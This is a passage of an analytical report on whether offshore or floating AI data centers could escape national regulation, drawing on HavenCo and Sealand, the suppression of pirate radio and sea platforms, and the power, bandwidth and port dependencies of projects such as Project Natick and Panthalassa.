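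American courts had already dealt with the same trick in banking. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), the operators of a Ponzi scheme had put money in an offshore trust whose terms removed them as trustees if a court ordered them to bring it back. The Ninth Circuit found that they still controlled the money and upheld the finding of contempt. Hosting with HavenCo also failed to shield at least one customer, which sold unauthorized software for speeding up IBM minicomputers. IBM sued, and the customer eventually settled in 2005.

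Zittrain's argument is the best supported of these for identifiable customers with something to lose, but it doesn't cover customers nobody can identify. HavenCo hoped to serve such people with servers encrypted so thoroughly that its own staff couldn't see what the servers were doing, but it never had the money to deploy the planned tamper-resistant hardware.

### Too little law

Grimmelmann thinks these explanations are correct but incomplete, because they treat law only as something governments imposed on HavenCo. He thinks the company also needed law, and failed because it had too little of it. HavenCo relied on international law to keep Britain off the platform, and on Sealand's law to make the Bates family keep its promises.

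In their business plan, the founders judged a breach of contract by the family unlikely because HavenCo's staff would occupy and control the platform. Under Sealand's constitution, the prince was both lawmaker and executive, and the tribunal could only advise him. Sealand also had almost no residents who could have put pressure on him.

Suing abroad was no better, because a foreign court could not have ruled against Sealand without first deciding that it had jurisdiction there. That would have destroyed the one thing HavenCo was selling, which was independence from foreign courts. Lackey gave this as a reason for not suing, along with HavenCo's lack of assets worth winning. Any business has the same problem if only courts whose authority it denies can enforce its contracts.

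This convincingly explains how HavenCo ended but does less to explain why the company was so small. By the time of the takeover, HavenCo had already lost customers to the long outage and was in breach of its agreement with Sealand. Even a fair Sealand court might well have ruled for the family on the unpaid money.

The restrictions that came before the takeover strengthen the argument. Besides the film service, the family blocked a gold-backed electronic currency, and Lackey began launching new services without telling them. He complained that HavenCo faced more restrictions than an American internet provider. No law on Sealand stopped the family from changing the terms as it went along.

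The family also had good reasons to be careful about Britain. Michael Bates ran a shellfish business in Essex, and the prosecution of 1968 had shown that the Bateses could be taken to court if they came ashore. Roy Bates told an American interviewer in 2001 that Sealand wouldn't do anything "anti-British". Sealand's head of security counted on Britain to keep foreign powers and terrorists away from the platform. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the only man on board. Sealand, the state that was meant to protect HavenCo, was therefore in practice one more intermediary that Britain could pressure, although there is no sign that Britain ever told it to restrain the company.

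In a 2012 blog post, *And We Are Live at Ars Technica*, Grimmelmann calls HavenCo's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. That seems right, but it means that the case can't show which cause would have been decisive for a better-run company. The case is also very weak evidence on whether a determined state could have shut HavenCo down, since no state tried. Lackey believed one could, telling a conference in 2002 that if Osama bin Laden were on Sealand, he would expect the United States to wipe it out in minutes.

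### The missing customers

HavenCo expected plenty of people to pay for a place outside the law, but they didn't. Grimmelmann's explanation starts with legitimate companies. A firm that wants to do business in a country usually needs offices, employees or bank accounts there, and the country's courts can reach all of them. When a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from buying Nazi memorabilia in its auctions, Yahoo had French offices and sold advertising aimed at French users, so moving its servers to the North Sea would not have protected it. The whole company would have had to move to escape the court, and Sealand had room for only a few people.

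Most companies also had little need for a data haven, because developed countries restrict different things and a business could often find an ordinary country where its activity was legal. American servers hosted hate speech that was illegal in Europe, and European servers hosted gambling that was illegal in the United States. The only client HavenCo named publicly was the Tibetan government in exile, which wanted protection from China. By 2012, a company in Arkansas was hosting the exile government's website.

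Criminals had cheaper options than HavenCo. Somebody who needed a secret server could rent one from a large hosting company with a stolen credit card. Later, criminal groups took over huge numbers of home computers and used them for free. People who only wanted to copy music illegally didn't need a data haven either, because Napster, which launched the year before HavenCo, let them share files directly from their own computers.

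That left a narrow market. The ideal customer paid its bills reliably, did something that was illegal in every country where hosting was convenient, and had no people or property in the countries whose laws it was breaking. Online casinos came closest, but they still needed banks.

HavenCo's ten customers probably understate the demand, because the company was bad at selling. After the launch, the founders spent most of their time on the press, nobody was responsible for sales, and the company lost or mishandled nearly all the first inquiries. The timing had been favorable, since HavenCo attracted attention just as the British media were full of alarm about a new surveillance law, as Pinsent Masons' *World's first data haven on the rocks* notes. A competent company with a reliable connection would surely have signed up more customers, but it would still have had to charge them for running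 servers on an old fort at sea, and most would still have had something to lose on land.

A company that trains large AI models looks much more like Yahoo than like the ideal HavenCo customer. It has employees, investors and paying users in many countries, so moving its chips offshore would leave nearly everything else within reach of national law.

HavenCo's website went offline in 2008. Sealand tried again a few years later, and Mother Jones' *The World's Most Notorious Micronation Has the Secret to Protecting Your Data* reports that Freedman got an unexpected email from its prince. By 2003, Lackey no longer thought that one place outside the law was the answer, and he told the conference that year that what mattered was having copies in many places. His next venture, metacolo, copied customers' data across nine data centers, and he planned to put servers inside other companies' buildings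 in countries whose laws suited each customer.

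## How states shut down pirate radio, artificial islands and seasteads

No government tried to close HavenCo, but several acted against pirate radio. In the mid-1960s, as many as eleven unlicensed stations were broadcasting to northern Europe from ships, disused forts and one purpose-built platform, all outside territorial waters. *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting* (Robertson, 1982) explains that most European countries had a state broadcasting monopoly that carried no advertising and played little pop music. The pirates offered both advertising and pop. A survey commissioned by Radio Caroline in 1966 put the audiences of the station and its rival Radio London at over eight million.

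Governments complained that the pirates interfered with other stations and with ship and aircraft radios. Robertson doubts that this was their main reason for acting, because many stations on land broke frequency rules too. In May 1967, 315 of Europe's 521 medium-wave stations were operating outside the agreed frequency plan. He thinks the governments were more concerned about the threat to their monopolies.

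### Outlawing the support from shore

The governments had little legal basis for boarding the ships. In 1959 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, banned broadcasting from ships outside national territory. But it left enforcement to its member states, and on the high seas this fell to the flag state, which might not be a member or might have no interest in acting. Britain, the main target of the broadcasts, was also disputing Iceland's claims to distant fishing grounds, and Robertson suggests that it did not want to claim wider powers at sea and so set a precedent Iceland could use.

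A pirate station depended on the country it broadcast to. Its food, fuel and disc jockeys usually came out by boat from the nearest port. Its income came from advertisers, and only firms that sold goods in that country had reason to advertise. Governments could punish the suppliers, disc jockeys and advertisers on land without acting against the ship itself.

The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965) committed each member state to make it a crime to run a pirate station or knowingly collaborate with one. Collaboration included providing supplies, repairs or transport, producing material for broadcast, and selling advertising services. A state had to apply these rules to its own nationals even on the high seas, and to foreigners who helped from its territory. The agreement created no new kind of jurisdiction, but it meant that a station's owners could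 no longer simply move their supply base to the next country along the coast if that country had also joined.

Britain's version, the *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, covered suppliers and advertisers as well as broadcasters. A British subject who worked on a foreign pirate ship on the high seas faced up to two years in prison. So did anyone in Britain who supplied goods for the "sustentation or comfort" of the people on board, ferried them out, wrote a script for them, gave them a record to play or published the times of their programs. Advertising counted as taking place wherever people could receive the broadcast. If a station implied that a company had sponsored a program, the law presumed that the company had advertised unless it could prove otherwise. The act made exceptions for rescue and medical help. It did not give the police power to board a foreign ship on the high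 seas or make it an offence for a foreigner to broadcast from one.

Most of the British pirates closed before the act took effect in August 1967, and the BBC launched its own pop station, Radio 1, the following month. Robertson thinks the established broadcasters could have put the pirates out of business within weeks at any time by copying their programs.

The forts in the Thames Estuary needed a different remedy, since they were structures that Britain itself had built and nobody could give them a foreign flag. In 1964 Britain redrew the baseline from which it measured its territorial sea, using a new treaty rule on bays, and several forts that had been outside British waters were suddenly inside them. The 1967 act then banned broadcasting from them. (Sealand's fort was farther out, and Britain left it alone.)

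### How long the survivors lasted

Radio Caroline kept broadcasting after the act. It moved its offices and supply base to Amsterdam, because the Netherlands had not yet passed a similar law, and mixed dummy commercials with real ones so that prosecutors could not tell which advertisers were paying. It went off the air in March 1968, when the Dutch company that serviced its two ships towed them into port over unpaid bills. Caroline returned in the early 1970s and broadcast on and off until its ship sank in a storm in March 1980 (Robertson gives the year as 1979). It came back on another ship in 1983 and stopped broadcasting from the sea in November 1990, 23 years after Parliament outlawed it.

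Other stations were also hard to shut down. Radio Syd resumed its broadcasts to Sweden several times after a court fined its director, and even after a court sentenced the director to prison. Radio Veronica broadcast to the Netherlands from 1960 until a Dutch law against the pirate ships took effect in 1974. Radio Northsea annoyed the British government so much that the government jammed its signal in 1970.

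In May 1971 three frogmen blew up part of Radio Northsea's ship, and a Dutch court later jailed a director of Veronica, a competing station, for his part in the attack. Although Radio Northsea was outside Dutch jurisdiction, it still depended on the Dutch navy for help. According to Time's *The Warring Pirates*, a Dutch tug, a Rotterdam fireboat and a navy frigate carrying 250 marines came to the rescue and put out the fire. The station was back on the air by 4 a.m.

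Shore-based laws made pirate radio unprofitable for most operators, but a determined one could stay on the air as long as some nearby port would serve its ship. States eventually agreed to allow boarding at sea. Article 109 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires all states to cooperate in suppressing unauthorized broadcasting from the high seas. The flag state and the broadcasters' own states may prosecute, and so may any state where people can receive the broadcast or where it interferes with authorized radio. Any of these states may also arrest the people and the ship on the high seas and seize the equipment.

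This was a large exception to the flag state's exclusive authority, and it passed with hardly any debate. Nine European states proposed it in 1974, and Robertson found only two brief references to it in the conference's official records. He calls the exception "overkill" because the pirates' heyday was over and the older methods had largely worked. Radio Caroline's later history weakens that criticism a little. In August 1989, before the convention was in force, Dutch officers with British support boarded the station's ship on the high seas and wrecked or removed much of the equipment, but it was broadcasting again within weeks. A 1990 British act added a power to board foreign pirate ships on the high seas.

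Article 109 would not cover an AI data center, because it applies only to radio and television meant for the general public. But a treaty could copy its design and let any state seize an offshore data center's computers if the state's residents could use its AI service. Almost every government would then have a right to board. Judging by the radio case, the shipping nations might not resist much, although the 1974 proposal took twenty years to become binding law.

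### REM Island and Rose Island

States moved against platforms fixed to the seabed much faster than against the ships. In 1964 a group of Dutch businessmen had a steel platform, called REM Island, built in Ireland and set up on the seabed about ten kilometers off Noordwijk, outside the three-mile territorial sea. Radio and TV Noordzee began test transmissions from it in mid-August. On September 17 the lower house of the Dutch parliament voted 114 to 9 for a bill to stop the broadcasts.

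The *Wet installaties Noordzee* (North Sea Installations Act) of 1964 applied Dutch criminal law to anyone who committed an offence on a structure standing on the Dutch part of the continental shelf. Broadcasting without a licence was already illegal on land, and the act extended that ban to these structures. According to Robertson, the government argued that the high seas should not contain a legal vacuum. No existing rule determined which state governed a platform unrelated to oil or gas, so some state had to, and the nearest coastal state had the best claim because its interests were at stake. The argument was novel, but no other state protested.

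The act took effect on December 5. At sunrise twelve days later, police landed on the platform from navy helicopters. Knot (2023), in *42 jaar bleef het REM platform op zee bestaan*, writes that the first officer had to avoid the high-voltage antenna stretched over the deck and work out how to switch off the transmitter. The crew took photographs and offered no resistance. The police sealed the equipment, removed some vital parts and reported five technicians for prosecution, but arrested nobody.

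The owners had tried to put the platform beyond Dutch reach by selling it, days before the raid, to a London company called High Seas Television. The company's director then protested that the Dutch had no basis in international law. Journalists found that the owner of a London taxi firm had set up the company a month earlier and that its two shareholders had put in one pound each. Although the company was British, the British government did not defend the platform. Its only disagreement with the Dutch was that it preferred to deal with pirates by international agreement.

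The raid was also very unpopular. In a poll, 81 percent of television owners in the western Netherlands wanted TV Noordzee to continue as a licensed broadcaster. Supporters founded an association called TROS for this purpose, and it had 230,000 members by the end of December. The Dutch state had silenced the platform within four months, but demand for its programs continued, and TROS later won a place in the public broadcasting system.

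Italy dealt with a similar platform without passing a new law. Giorgio Rosa, an engineer from Bologna, built it on pillars about 11.5 kilometers off Rimini, just outside Italy's six-mile territorial waters, and opened it to tourists. In May 1968 he declared it the independent Republic of Rose Island, with Esperanto as its official language. Italian police occupied it the following month. The authorities treated it as an unauthorized structure built by an Italian citizen, and suspected Rosa of trying to earn money from tourists without paying tax. His legal challenges failed. In February 1969 navy divers blew up the supports, and a storm later that month destroyed what remained.

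### The seastead off Phuket

In 1964 the Dutch had to argue that a coastal state could govern a platform outside its territorial sea. Since then the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has given coastal states authority over artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles out, which made the next case much easier.

The seasteading movement wants to build settlements at sea that compete with existing governments. *Seasteads, Landgrabs and International Law* traces its main organization, the Seasteading Institute, to ideas shared in 2008 by Patri Friedman, a Google engineer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, and the investor Peter Thiel. They imagined floating units that residents could detach and tow elsewhere if they disliked how a community was run, which would force governments to compete for citizens as firms compete for customers.

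In early 2019 the company Ocean Builders put a small octagonal cabin on a floating spar off Phuket, Thailand. The cabin was 14 nautical miles from shore, two miles outside the territorial sea. Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, lived there briefly.

On April 12 the Thai navy filed a criminal complaint against the couple, according to The Phuket News (2019). The charge was under Section 119 of the Criminal Code, which sets a penalty of death or life imprisonment for acts that bring part of the country under foreign sovereignty or damage its independence. The government also revoked Elwartowski's visa, Daily Sabah (2019) reported. The couple had gone into hiding by the time the navy boarded the empty cabin on April 20. Two days later about 300 personnel and three vessels came to remove it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Thai Navy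 Tows Away "Seasteading" Platform* (2019).

The navy cited safety as well as the threat to sovereignty. A vice admiral told the Bangkok Post that the structure had no warning light, stood on a route used by oil tankers and risked overturning. The Nation's *Seastead dismantled and being towed to port* reported a third justification from the navy, that the cabin was inside Thailand's exclusive economic zone.

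Thailand had a good case for removing the cabin, because Ocean Builders had put it up without the permission that Article 60 requires. Ocean Builders might have argued that the cabin was a vessel, but the cabin had no flag to protect it. The case for the capital charge was poor. A coastal state is not sovereign over its economic zone, so it is hard to see how two people in a cabin there could have taken any territory from Thailand. Elwartowski called the charge "ridiculous" (Doherty, 2019).

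### The Satoshi and seasteading in 2026

The people behind Ocean Builders next tried to work with a government. In late 2020 they bought a retired cruise ship, the *Pacific Dawn*, for about $9.5 million, renamed it the *Satoshi* after the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin, and planned to anchor it off Panama as a floating community for cryptocurrency enthusiasts. Panama was willing to have it, but it was still legally a ship, so it needed a professional crew and safety certificates and had to follow rules on where it could discharge sewage. Meeting these requirements cost money even if the ship never moved.

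The plan failed because the owners could not find an insurer to cover the ship in its new role, and they could not operate it without cover. They canceled the project in December 2020, before anyone had moved in, and agreed to sell the ship for scrap. A British cruise line bought it instead in 2021, and it went back to carrying tourists. No state had to act against the *Satoshi*, because the ordinary requirements for running a large ship were enough to stop it. But governments can also use insurance to stop a particular kind of vessel, by forbidding insurers to cover it.

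Since then, seasteaders have mostly worked with a government's consent. Ocean Builders moved its work on floating homes to coastal waters under Panama's sovereignty. The Seasteading Institute had already tried this approach in French Polynesia, whose government signed a preliminary agreement in 2017 but let it lapse after local opposition.

The most ambitious current project is Palmer Luckey's. Luckey, who sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook and later co-founded the weapons maker Anduril, announced in November 2026 that he had long been developing SLAB, a seastead designed to last 1,000 years and house industries such as oil refining, metal processing and medical research. Fox and Lion's *Palmer Luckey reveals SLAB seastead for U.S. industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and some friends funded it at a $1 billion valuation in 2017 and that it "still has a long way to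 go." He was responding to expected press reports that SLAB was a floating AI data center, and said it was "way cooler than that".

Palmer Luckey has said he wants his SLAB seastead to be free of "state/local laws", meaning those of places like California, and presents the project as a way to make America stronger. Some of the coverage made it sound like a new Sealand. Engadget's summary of Dent's (2026) story, *Palmer Luckey says his SLAB seastead is 'way cooler'*, calls it a "lawless city state", and the headline of TechSpot's *Palmer Luckey plans to build a sovereign city at sea* (2026) describes it as free from US laws. Federal law would still apply, however, and might bring some state law with it, since Congress has long used the neighboring state's law to govern certain structures fixed to the US continental shelf.

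Even sympathizers now doubt that moving data centers offshore would free them from regulation. *Should data centers go seasteading?* (2026), published in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that has covered the seasteading movement warmly, points out that the companies running the data centers would still be based in some existing country and have to obey its rules.

### What decided how quickly states acted

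States acted quickly against the fixed platforms and the Thai cabin. The Netherlands passed a law and sent helicopters to REM Island within four months of the first test transmission, and Italy occupied Rose Island within two months of its declaration of independence. Thailand removed the cabin ten days after the navy's complaint. But pirate radio ships lasted for years, and the Netherlands let Radio Veronica broadcast from one for nearly a decade after the raid on REM Island.

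States were probably more willing to use force against these structures than against ships because no government backed the structures. A ship could claim a foreign flag, so removing it by force risked a quarrel with another state and a precedent that a naval power might regret. The seriousness of the harm doesn't explain the difference, since REM Island's main offence was to show American television series. Declaring independence seems to have made matters worse for Rosa, and being suspected of it seems to have done the same for Elwartowski. Both governments reacted as much to the challenge to their authority as to anything that happened on board.

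Some states needed new laws, which delayed them but did not stop them. Italy and Thailand used existing laws. The Dutch parliament needed less than four months to act. Britain took more than three years from Radio Caroline's first broadcast in 1964, and much of that delay was political, because millions of voters liked the stations.

These cases may be a poor guide to what would happen to a large AI data center. The targets were small, nearly defenseless and within a short boat ride of a country that could easily act against them. Removing Elwartowski's cabin took a few ships and a few days. A facility worth billions of dollars would have lawyers, lobbyists and probably the support of a government that wanted the jobs or the taxes.

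Distance is the most important part of this objection. The Dutch and Thai legal grounds both required the structure to be on the coastal state's continental shelf or in its exclusive economic zone. A floating data center beyond those limits, registered in a willing country, would resemble the pirate ships more than the platforms, and the ships are a much less encouraging precedent for governments. A poor coastal state with a small navy might also be unable to do what Thailand did.

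But a large data center's size would also make it more dependent on supplies from shore. A pirate radio station could survive on a ship with a transmitter, some records and an occasional delivery of diesel. A data center would need far more, much of it from companies that could not hide their involvement as Caroline's advertisers did, so laws like those of the 1960s would probably hurt it more. A company training a model for its own use would have one advantage, because it would need no customers in the target country, whereas pirate radio had to reach the public there to earn anything. A ban on dealing with the company would therefore have to work through its suppliers and lenders.

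Size alone would also be unlikely to deter a government that thought a facility was dangerous. The Dutch sent police and navy helicopters just to stop a television station that most of its viewers wanted to keep.

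## Floating and underwater data centers and their ties to shore

Microsoft put servers on the seabed years before the current AI boom, and companies in China, Japan and Singapore have since built or planned similar sites. Nearly all of these sites are in port or a few miles from land. The companies wanted cold water, space or a faster way to get electricity, all of which are available within a state's territory. A few newer ventures want to operate hundreds of miles out, where the first premise of the argument for escape could be true.

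### Sites in coastal waters

The best-known underwater data center was Microsoft's Project Natick. In 2018 the company lowered a steel cylinder holding 864 servers onto the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it there for two years. A cable from shore supplied about 240 kilowatts of electricity and carried the data. Microsoft wanted to know whether seawater could cool the servers and whether they would last in a sealed container that nobody could open. The servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of those on land, according to *马斯克上天之后，AI算力又瞄准了大海* (袁, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. But the project never got past the experimental stage, and by 2024 Microsoft had ended it.

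A Chinese company has put data center modules on the seabed off Hainan, with cables to shore. Another site, off Shanghai's Lingang district, has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts and gets most of its power from offshore wind. 袁 expected it to start operating in 2026. Both sites use the sea for cooling and save land on a crowded coast.

Other projects use floating data centers close to shore. In Yokohama, the shipping line NYK and its partners planned to test a small data center on a platform in the port, powered by solar panels and batteries. In Singapore, where land is very scarce, the infrastructure company Keppel has been developing a floating data center for a site beside the shore. Another Japanese shipping line, Mitsui O.S.K., wants to moor a data center ship in port and power it from land or from a second vessel, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces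 rough waters* (2026).

Floating data center designs are getting bigger. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes plans ranging from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts. Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, is working on a 50-megawatt version that can run on liquefied natural gas. The startup Atomarine proposes barges of 75 to 100 megawatts. Its website, *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*, advertises "location-agnostic deployment", but the company plans to moor the barges in coastal waters and connect them to shore. A power vessel alongside each group of barges would supply electricity, burning gas at first, and might later carry a nuclear reactor.

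Natick was in British waters, the Hainan and Shanghai sites are in Chinese waters, and the Yokohama and Singapore projects are in or beside a port. The state that controls those waters can therefore shut down the computers about as easily as it could on land. Operators also need that state's permission. The American company DeepGreen had to apply for federal permits just to study possible sites for tidal-powered data centers on the seabed off Maine and Alaska.

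The idea of using the sea for power as well as cooling predates all of these projects. In 2008 a Google patent application described data centers on anchored ships that would generate electricity from the motion of the water to run the computers or their cooling pumps. The architecture blog BLDGBLOG quoted the application, and a reader soon commented that such ships might help Google to "skirt jurisdictional issues", though the quoted passage was about power and cooling. Google is not known to have built such a ship.

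### Panthalassa

Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, has raised far more money than other ventures that would work in the open ocean. Its founders started it in 2016 because they expected electricity grids to fall behind the demand for computing by about 2030. They decided to put the computers where the energy was. Sending power back to land would have needed undersea cables, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a few miles, according to an estimate by Bryson Robertson, an energy researcher, in Latitude Media's *Are Thiel-funded floating data centers enough to make wave energy pencil?*

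The company's machine, which it calls a node, is a steel float with a hollow tube reaching 50 to 80 meters down into the water, like an upright lollipop. As the node rises and falls with the waves, its shape forces seawater up the tube into a pressurized reservoir. The water runs back down through a turbine, which drives a generator. The electricity powers AI chips in a sealed container cooled by the sea, and a satellite service such as Starlink carries the results to land.

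A node has no anchor or cable. As it bobs up and down, the lower part of its hull pushes water backwards, so the node is always moving forward and only needs steering. Garth Sheldon-Coulson, the chief executive, told Latitude Media that a node can travel to its working area and return on command.

Panthalassa announced a $140 million round in May 2026, led by Peter Thiel, an early funder of the Seasteading Institute. On December 3 it said it had raised another $250 million. Turoczy (2026), in *Portland's Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*, puts the new valuation at nearly $2 billion, about twice its spring valuation. In November the company opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, where it plans to build nodes on an assembly line.

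Panthalassa has only limited experience at sea. It tested prototypes in 2021 and 2024, which Sheldon-Coulson said had operated for periods of weeks. The company says they proved that computing at sea works, but Latitude Media reported that the two main prototypes, Ocean-1 and Ocean-2, carried no data center components. Sheldon-Coulson said that some earlier devices had done computing, but that the next series, Ocean-3, would be the first to do inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

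The first Ocean-3 was due in the water in October 2026. In early December it was still at its last stop before going to sea, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*. It is 52 meters long and will generate about 30 kilowatts. Haberler's *Panthalassa'nın dalga enerjili yüzen veri merkezi Ocean 3 Pasifik'e açılacak* (2026) reported that Panthalassa plans to bring it into service in 2027. The 200-kilowatt Ocean-4, the first commercial model, is due the same year, and Sheldon-Coulson expects to start deploying larger nodes in early 2028.

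The pilots will operate in the North Pacific off Oregon and Washington. Later fleets will mostly go to the Southern Hemisphere, where the waves are higher and steadier. The company wants to build factories nearby to avoid towing the nodes far. Those factories would give more countries leverage over the business.

It is unclear which flag the nodes will fly. The funding announcement doesn't mention one, and Latitude Media's host listed jurisdiction among the hard questions the idea raises, but the interview never returned to it. A machine that steers itself probably has a better claim to be a ship than a moored barge does, and as a ship it would need a flag for protection. The Jerusalem Post, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the vessel needs no permitting because it has no tether or anchor. That reason alone can't settle the permitting question within 200 nautical miles of the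 coast, where the coastal state has rights over energy production from the water.

The flag may not matter much for Panthalassa, because its headquarters, factory and main investors are in the United States and American courts have jurisdiction over it wherever the nodes go. The company presents the nodes as a way around slow grid connections and local opposition to data centers, and does not promise to put customers beyond the law. One of its investors, John Doerr, called the technology "a strategic asset that strengthens American technological leadership".

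Its competitors are further behind. The Scottish company Mocean Energy ran a 10-kilowatt wave generator at sea for 13 months and now wants to build floats that supply 500 kilowatts each from waves and sunlight. Its chief executive is targeting one gigawatt within five years, which would take 2,000 floats. Ocean Power Technologies, an American buoy maker, has signed a nonbinding letter of intent to explore the idea with a partner.

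### Powering 10,000 accelerators

The fictional Del Complex barge was supposed to carry 10,000 H100 accelerators. That is about 5 percent of the capacity of Google's Omaha site, a modest target for a company that wants to train large models. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking, cooling and other equipment, the barge would draw 14 megawatts day and night.

A good marine diesel engine burns roughly 200 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour. At 14 megawatts, the barge would need 336,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so it would burn about 67 tonnes of fuel daily, or about 2,000 tonnes a month.

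Del Complex said its barge would run on solar power. If panels average 40 watts per square meter, counting nights and cloudy weather, supplying 14 megawatts would take 350,000 square meters of panels, about 14 times the deck area of the largest container ships. No single hull could carry that many, so most would have to float alongside in the open ocean. The barge would also need about 170 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a twelve-hour night.

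Fuel is much more practical, and the operator could buy it well ahead. A large tanker carrying 100,000 tonnes would hold enough for four years. That fuel would cost $60 million at an assumed price of $600 a tonne, while the accelerators would cost $300 million at the price the press quoted for Del Complex. Some of the fuel might deteriorate before the engines burned it, but a few months' supply would be easy to store. The computers might therefore keep running long after a state closed its fuel docks to the barge.

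The law also makes refueling at sea easier. According to a workshop paper from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, 2026), the tribunal found in the *Norstar* case that supplying ships with fuel on the high seas "is part of the freedom of navigation". A coastal state would therefore struggle to justify stopping a foreign-flagged tanker on its way to the barge. But the tanker has to load somewhere, and governments could make it a crime to supply the barge from their ports, as Britain did with pirate radio.

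Wave-powered nodes would need no fuel. Sheldon-Coulson thinks the most economical node will produce about 400 kilowatts, enough for roughly 285 accelerators on the assumptions used here, so 35 nodes could replace the barge. Panthalassa estimates that each full-scale node would cost $1 million to $1.5 million to manufacture, according to Latitude Media. Thirty-five would therefore cost $35 million to $53 million, about as much as three years of diesel. However, the estimate excludes logistics and maintenance, and Panthalassa has not yet built a node that powerful. Replacing the barge with nodes the size of Ocean-3 would take more than 460 of them.

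The power supply would also be steady, if the company's simulations are right. They use 11 years of wave data from the regions where it wants to work, and suggest that a node with a few hours of battery storage could give its computers full power at least 99 percent of the time. In the calmest weather the computers would slow down, perhaps to half power for half a day, but would not stop.

Accelerators split among 35 drifting hulls would have no wires between them, so they would not be good for training large models, as Sheldon-Coulson acknowledged. The hulls could exchange data by radio when they are near each other, but he treats them as separate clusters. The wave-powered hulls would therefore mostly be limited to running models trained elsewhere, whereas a barge could train a fairly large model but would need fuel.

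### Cables and satellite links

The newest ocean cables can carry hundreds of terabits per second. An ordinary satellite terminal handles perhaps 100 megabits per second, and often less when uploading. The table compares how long typical transfers would take on each, assuming the operator of a moored barge has leased one terabit per second of cable capacity. A drifting node would have to use satellites, since a cable needs a fixed end.

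| Transfer | Amount of data | Cable, 1 terabit per second | Satellite, 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer of about 1,000 tokens | 4 kilobytes | Far less than a millisecond | 0.3 milliseconds |
| The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 8 seconds | 22 hours |
| 50 trillion tokens of training text | 200 terabytes | 27 minutes | 185 days |

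(A token is a short piece of text, about four characters long, and a model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The times leave out the delay while a signal travels.)

Answering questions in text takes very little bandwidth. Sheldon-Coulson told The Blaze that the inputs and outputs are only kilobytes in size. If each of the barge's 10,000 accelerators produced 1,000 tokens a second, their combined output would be about 320 megabits per second, which four satellite terminals could send. Requests can be much longer than answers, especially when a customer sends a whole code base, and images and video need far more bandwidth. But for text, satellites would probably be enough. The extra delay of about a tenth of a second hardly matters to somebody waiting minutes for an AI system to write a program.

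An operator could load training data onto a barge before leaving port instead of sending it by satellite, which looks impractical. Two hundred terabytes of text fits on about ten large hard drives. Training could then run for months with no link, and someone could bring the finished weights ashore on a single drive. Training on video would take many more drives, but they would still fit on a supply boat.

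Reinforcement learning falls in between. In this part of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores the results, and the developers use the scores to improve the model. Panthalassa expects this to become one of the main uses of its nodes. The nodes would run the attempts and send the results to a training cluster on land. But they also need updated copies of the model as it improves, and each full copy would take 22 hours to send, so they would often be working with an old version. Developers could send only the changes or use more terminals, though this would add some complexity or expense.

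Cable and satellite links both depend on companies that governments can give orders to. A cable comes ashore at a landing station, where the local state can order the operator to disconnect the barge. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, is an American company and can cut off a terminal remotely. A barge or node could switch to another satellite company if one would accept it as a customer, but that company would also be subject to a government's orders.

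Cables also break, and repairs are slow. The average wait before a repair begins is a month and a half, largely because of the permits needed in foreign waters, according to testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). The operator of a barge with a single cable would want a satellite terminal as a backup, as HavenCo did.

### Repairs, corrosion and storms

On land, a technician can replace a failed part within hours. A barge could carry technicians, but they would need food, relief crews and sometimes a doctor. Natick's designers left failed servers switched off. Panthalassa plans to bring a node back, which would take a week or two, replace its sealed computer module, and send it out again. In the company's models, which use failure rates from deployments on land, its computers would be available about 1 percent less of the time under this plan than those in an ordinary data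 center.

Sheldon-Coulson expects fewer failures than on land because the container is cold and dust-free, with nitrogen in place of oxygen. Natick, which also used nitrogen, gives this some support. But Natick sat still on the seabed for two years with ordinary servers inside, while a node would move up and down throughout its life in waves that average four meters or more. Sheldon-Coulson says vibration isn't a problem. As part of Samsung's project, the computer maker Supermicro, which has invested in Panthalassa, is still testing whether AI servers can survive at sea, according to James (2026), in *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*.

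The hull also has to survive at sea, where saltwater corrodes steel, marine organisms grow on it, and bad weather can keep repair crews from working. Panthalassa tries to reduce the need for repairs by making the turbine and its generator the only moving parts, and it designed the steel's coatings to last at least 15 years. Its prototypes have run for only weeks at a time, so it is not yet known whether the coatings will last that long.

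There is some reason for doubt because many wave-energy companies founded since the 1990s have closed or moved into other work, including two that failed in 2025. Michael Barnard, a consultant quoted by Latitude Media, argues that adding a data center to a wave-power machine only adds more hard problems. Bryson Robertson, who is more hopeful, has no doubt that engineers can build a structure that survives, since ships already cope with the worst ocean conditions. He thinks earlier companies failed largely because they could afford only one or two prototypes. Panthalassa has enough money to build several and learn from them, but its nodes may still be too expensive to run.

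Every repair plan includes a stop in port. Panthalassa's nodes would return there for new computers, and a fuel-burning barge would need engine parts and occasional shipyard work. A state with no right to board either on the high seas could seize the hardware when it reached port.

### Which tie fails first

If governments cut every tie on the same day, the data link would fail first. A company that sells answers to customers would lose its income within seconds, while its computers kept running. It might move to another satellite provider, but customers who rely on the service would start leaving, as HavenCo's did during its long outage.

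Losing its connection to shore would hardly affect a company training a model for its own use at first. The data would already be on board, and the company could send the trained model home by boat. The first limit would be fuel, which would last weeks or years depending on the size of the tanks. To stop the barge sooner, governments would have to persuade its flag state to act or find another legal ground for boarding.

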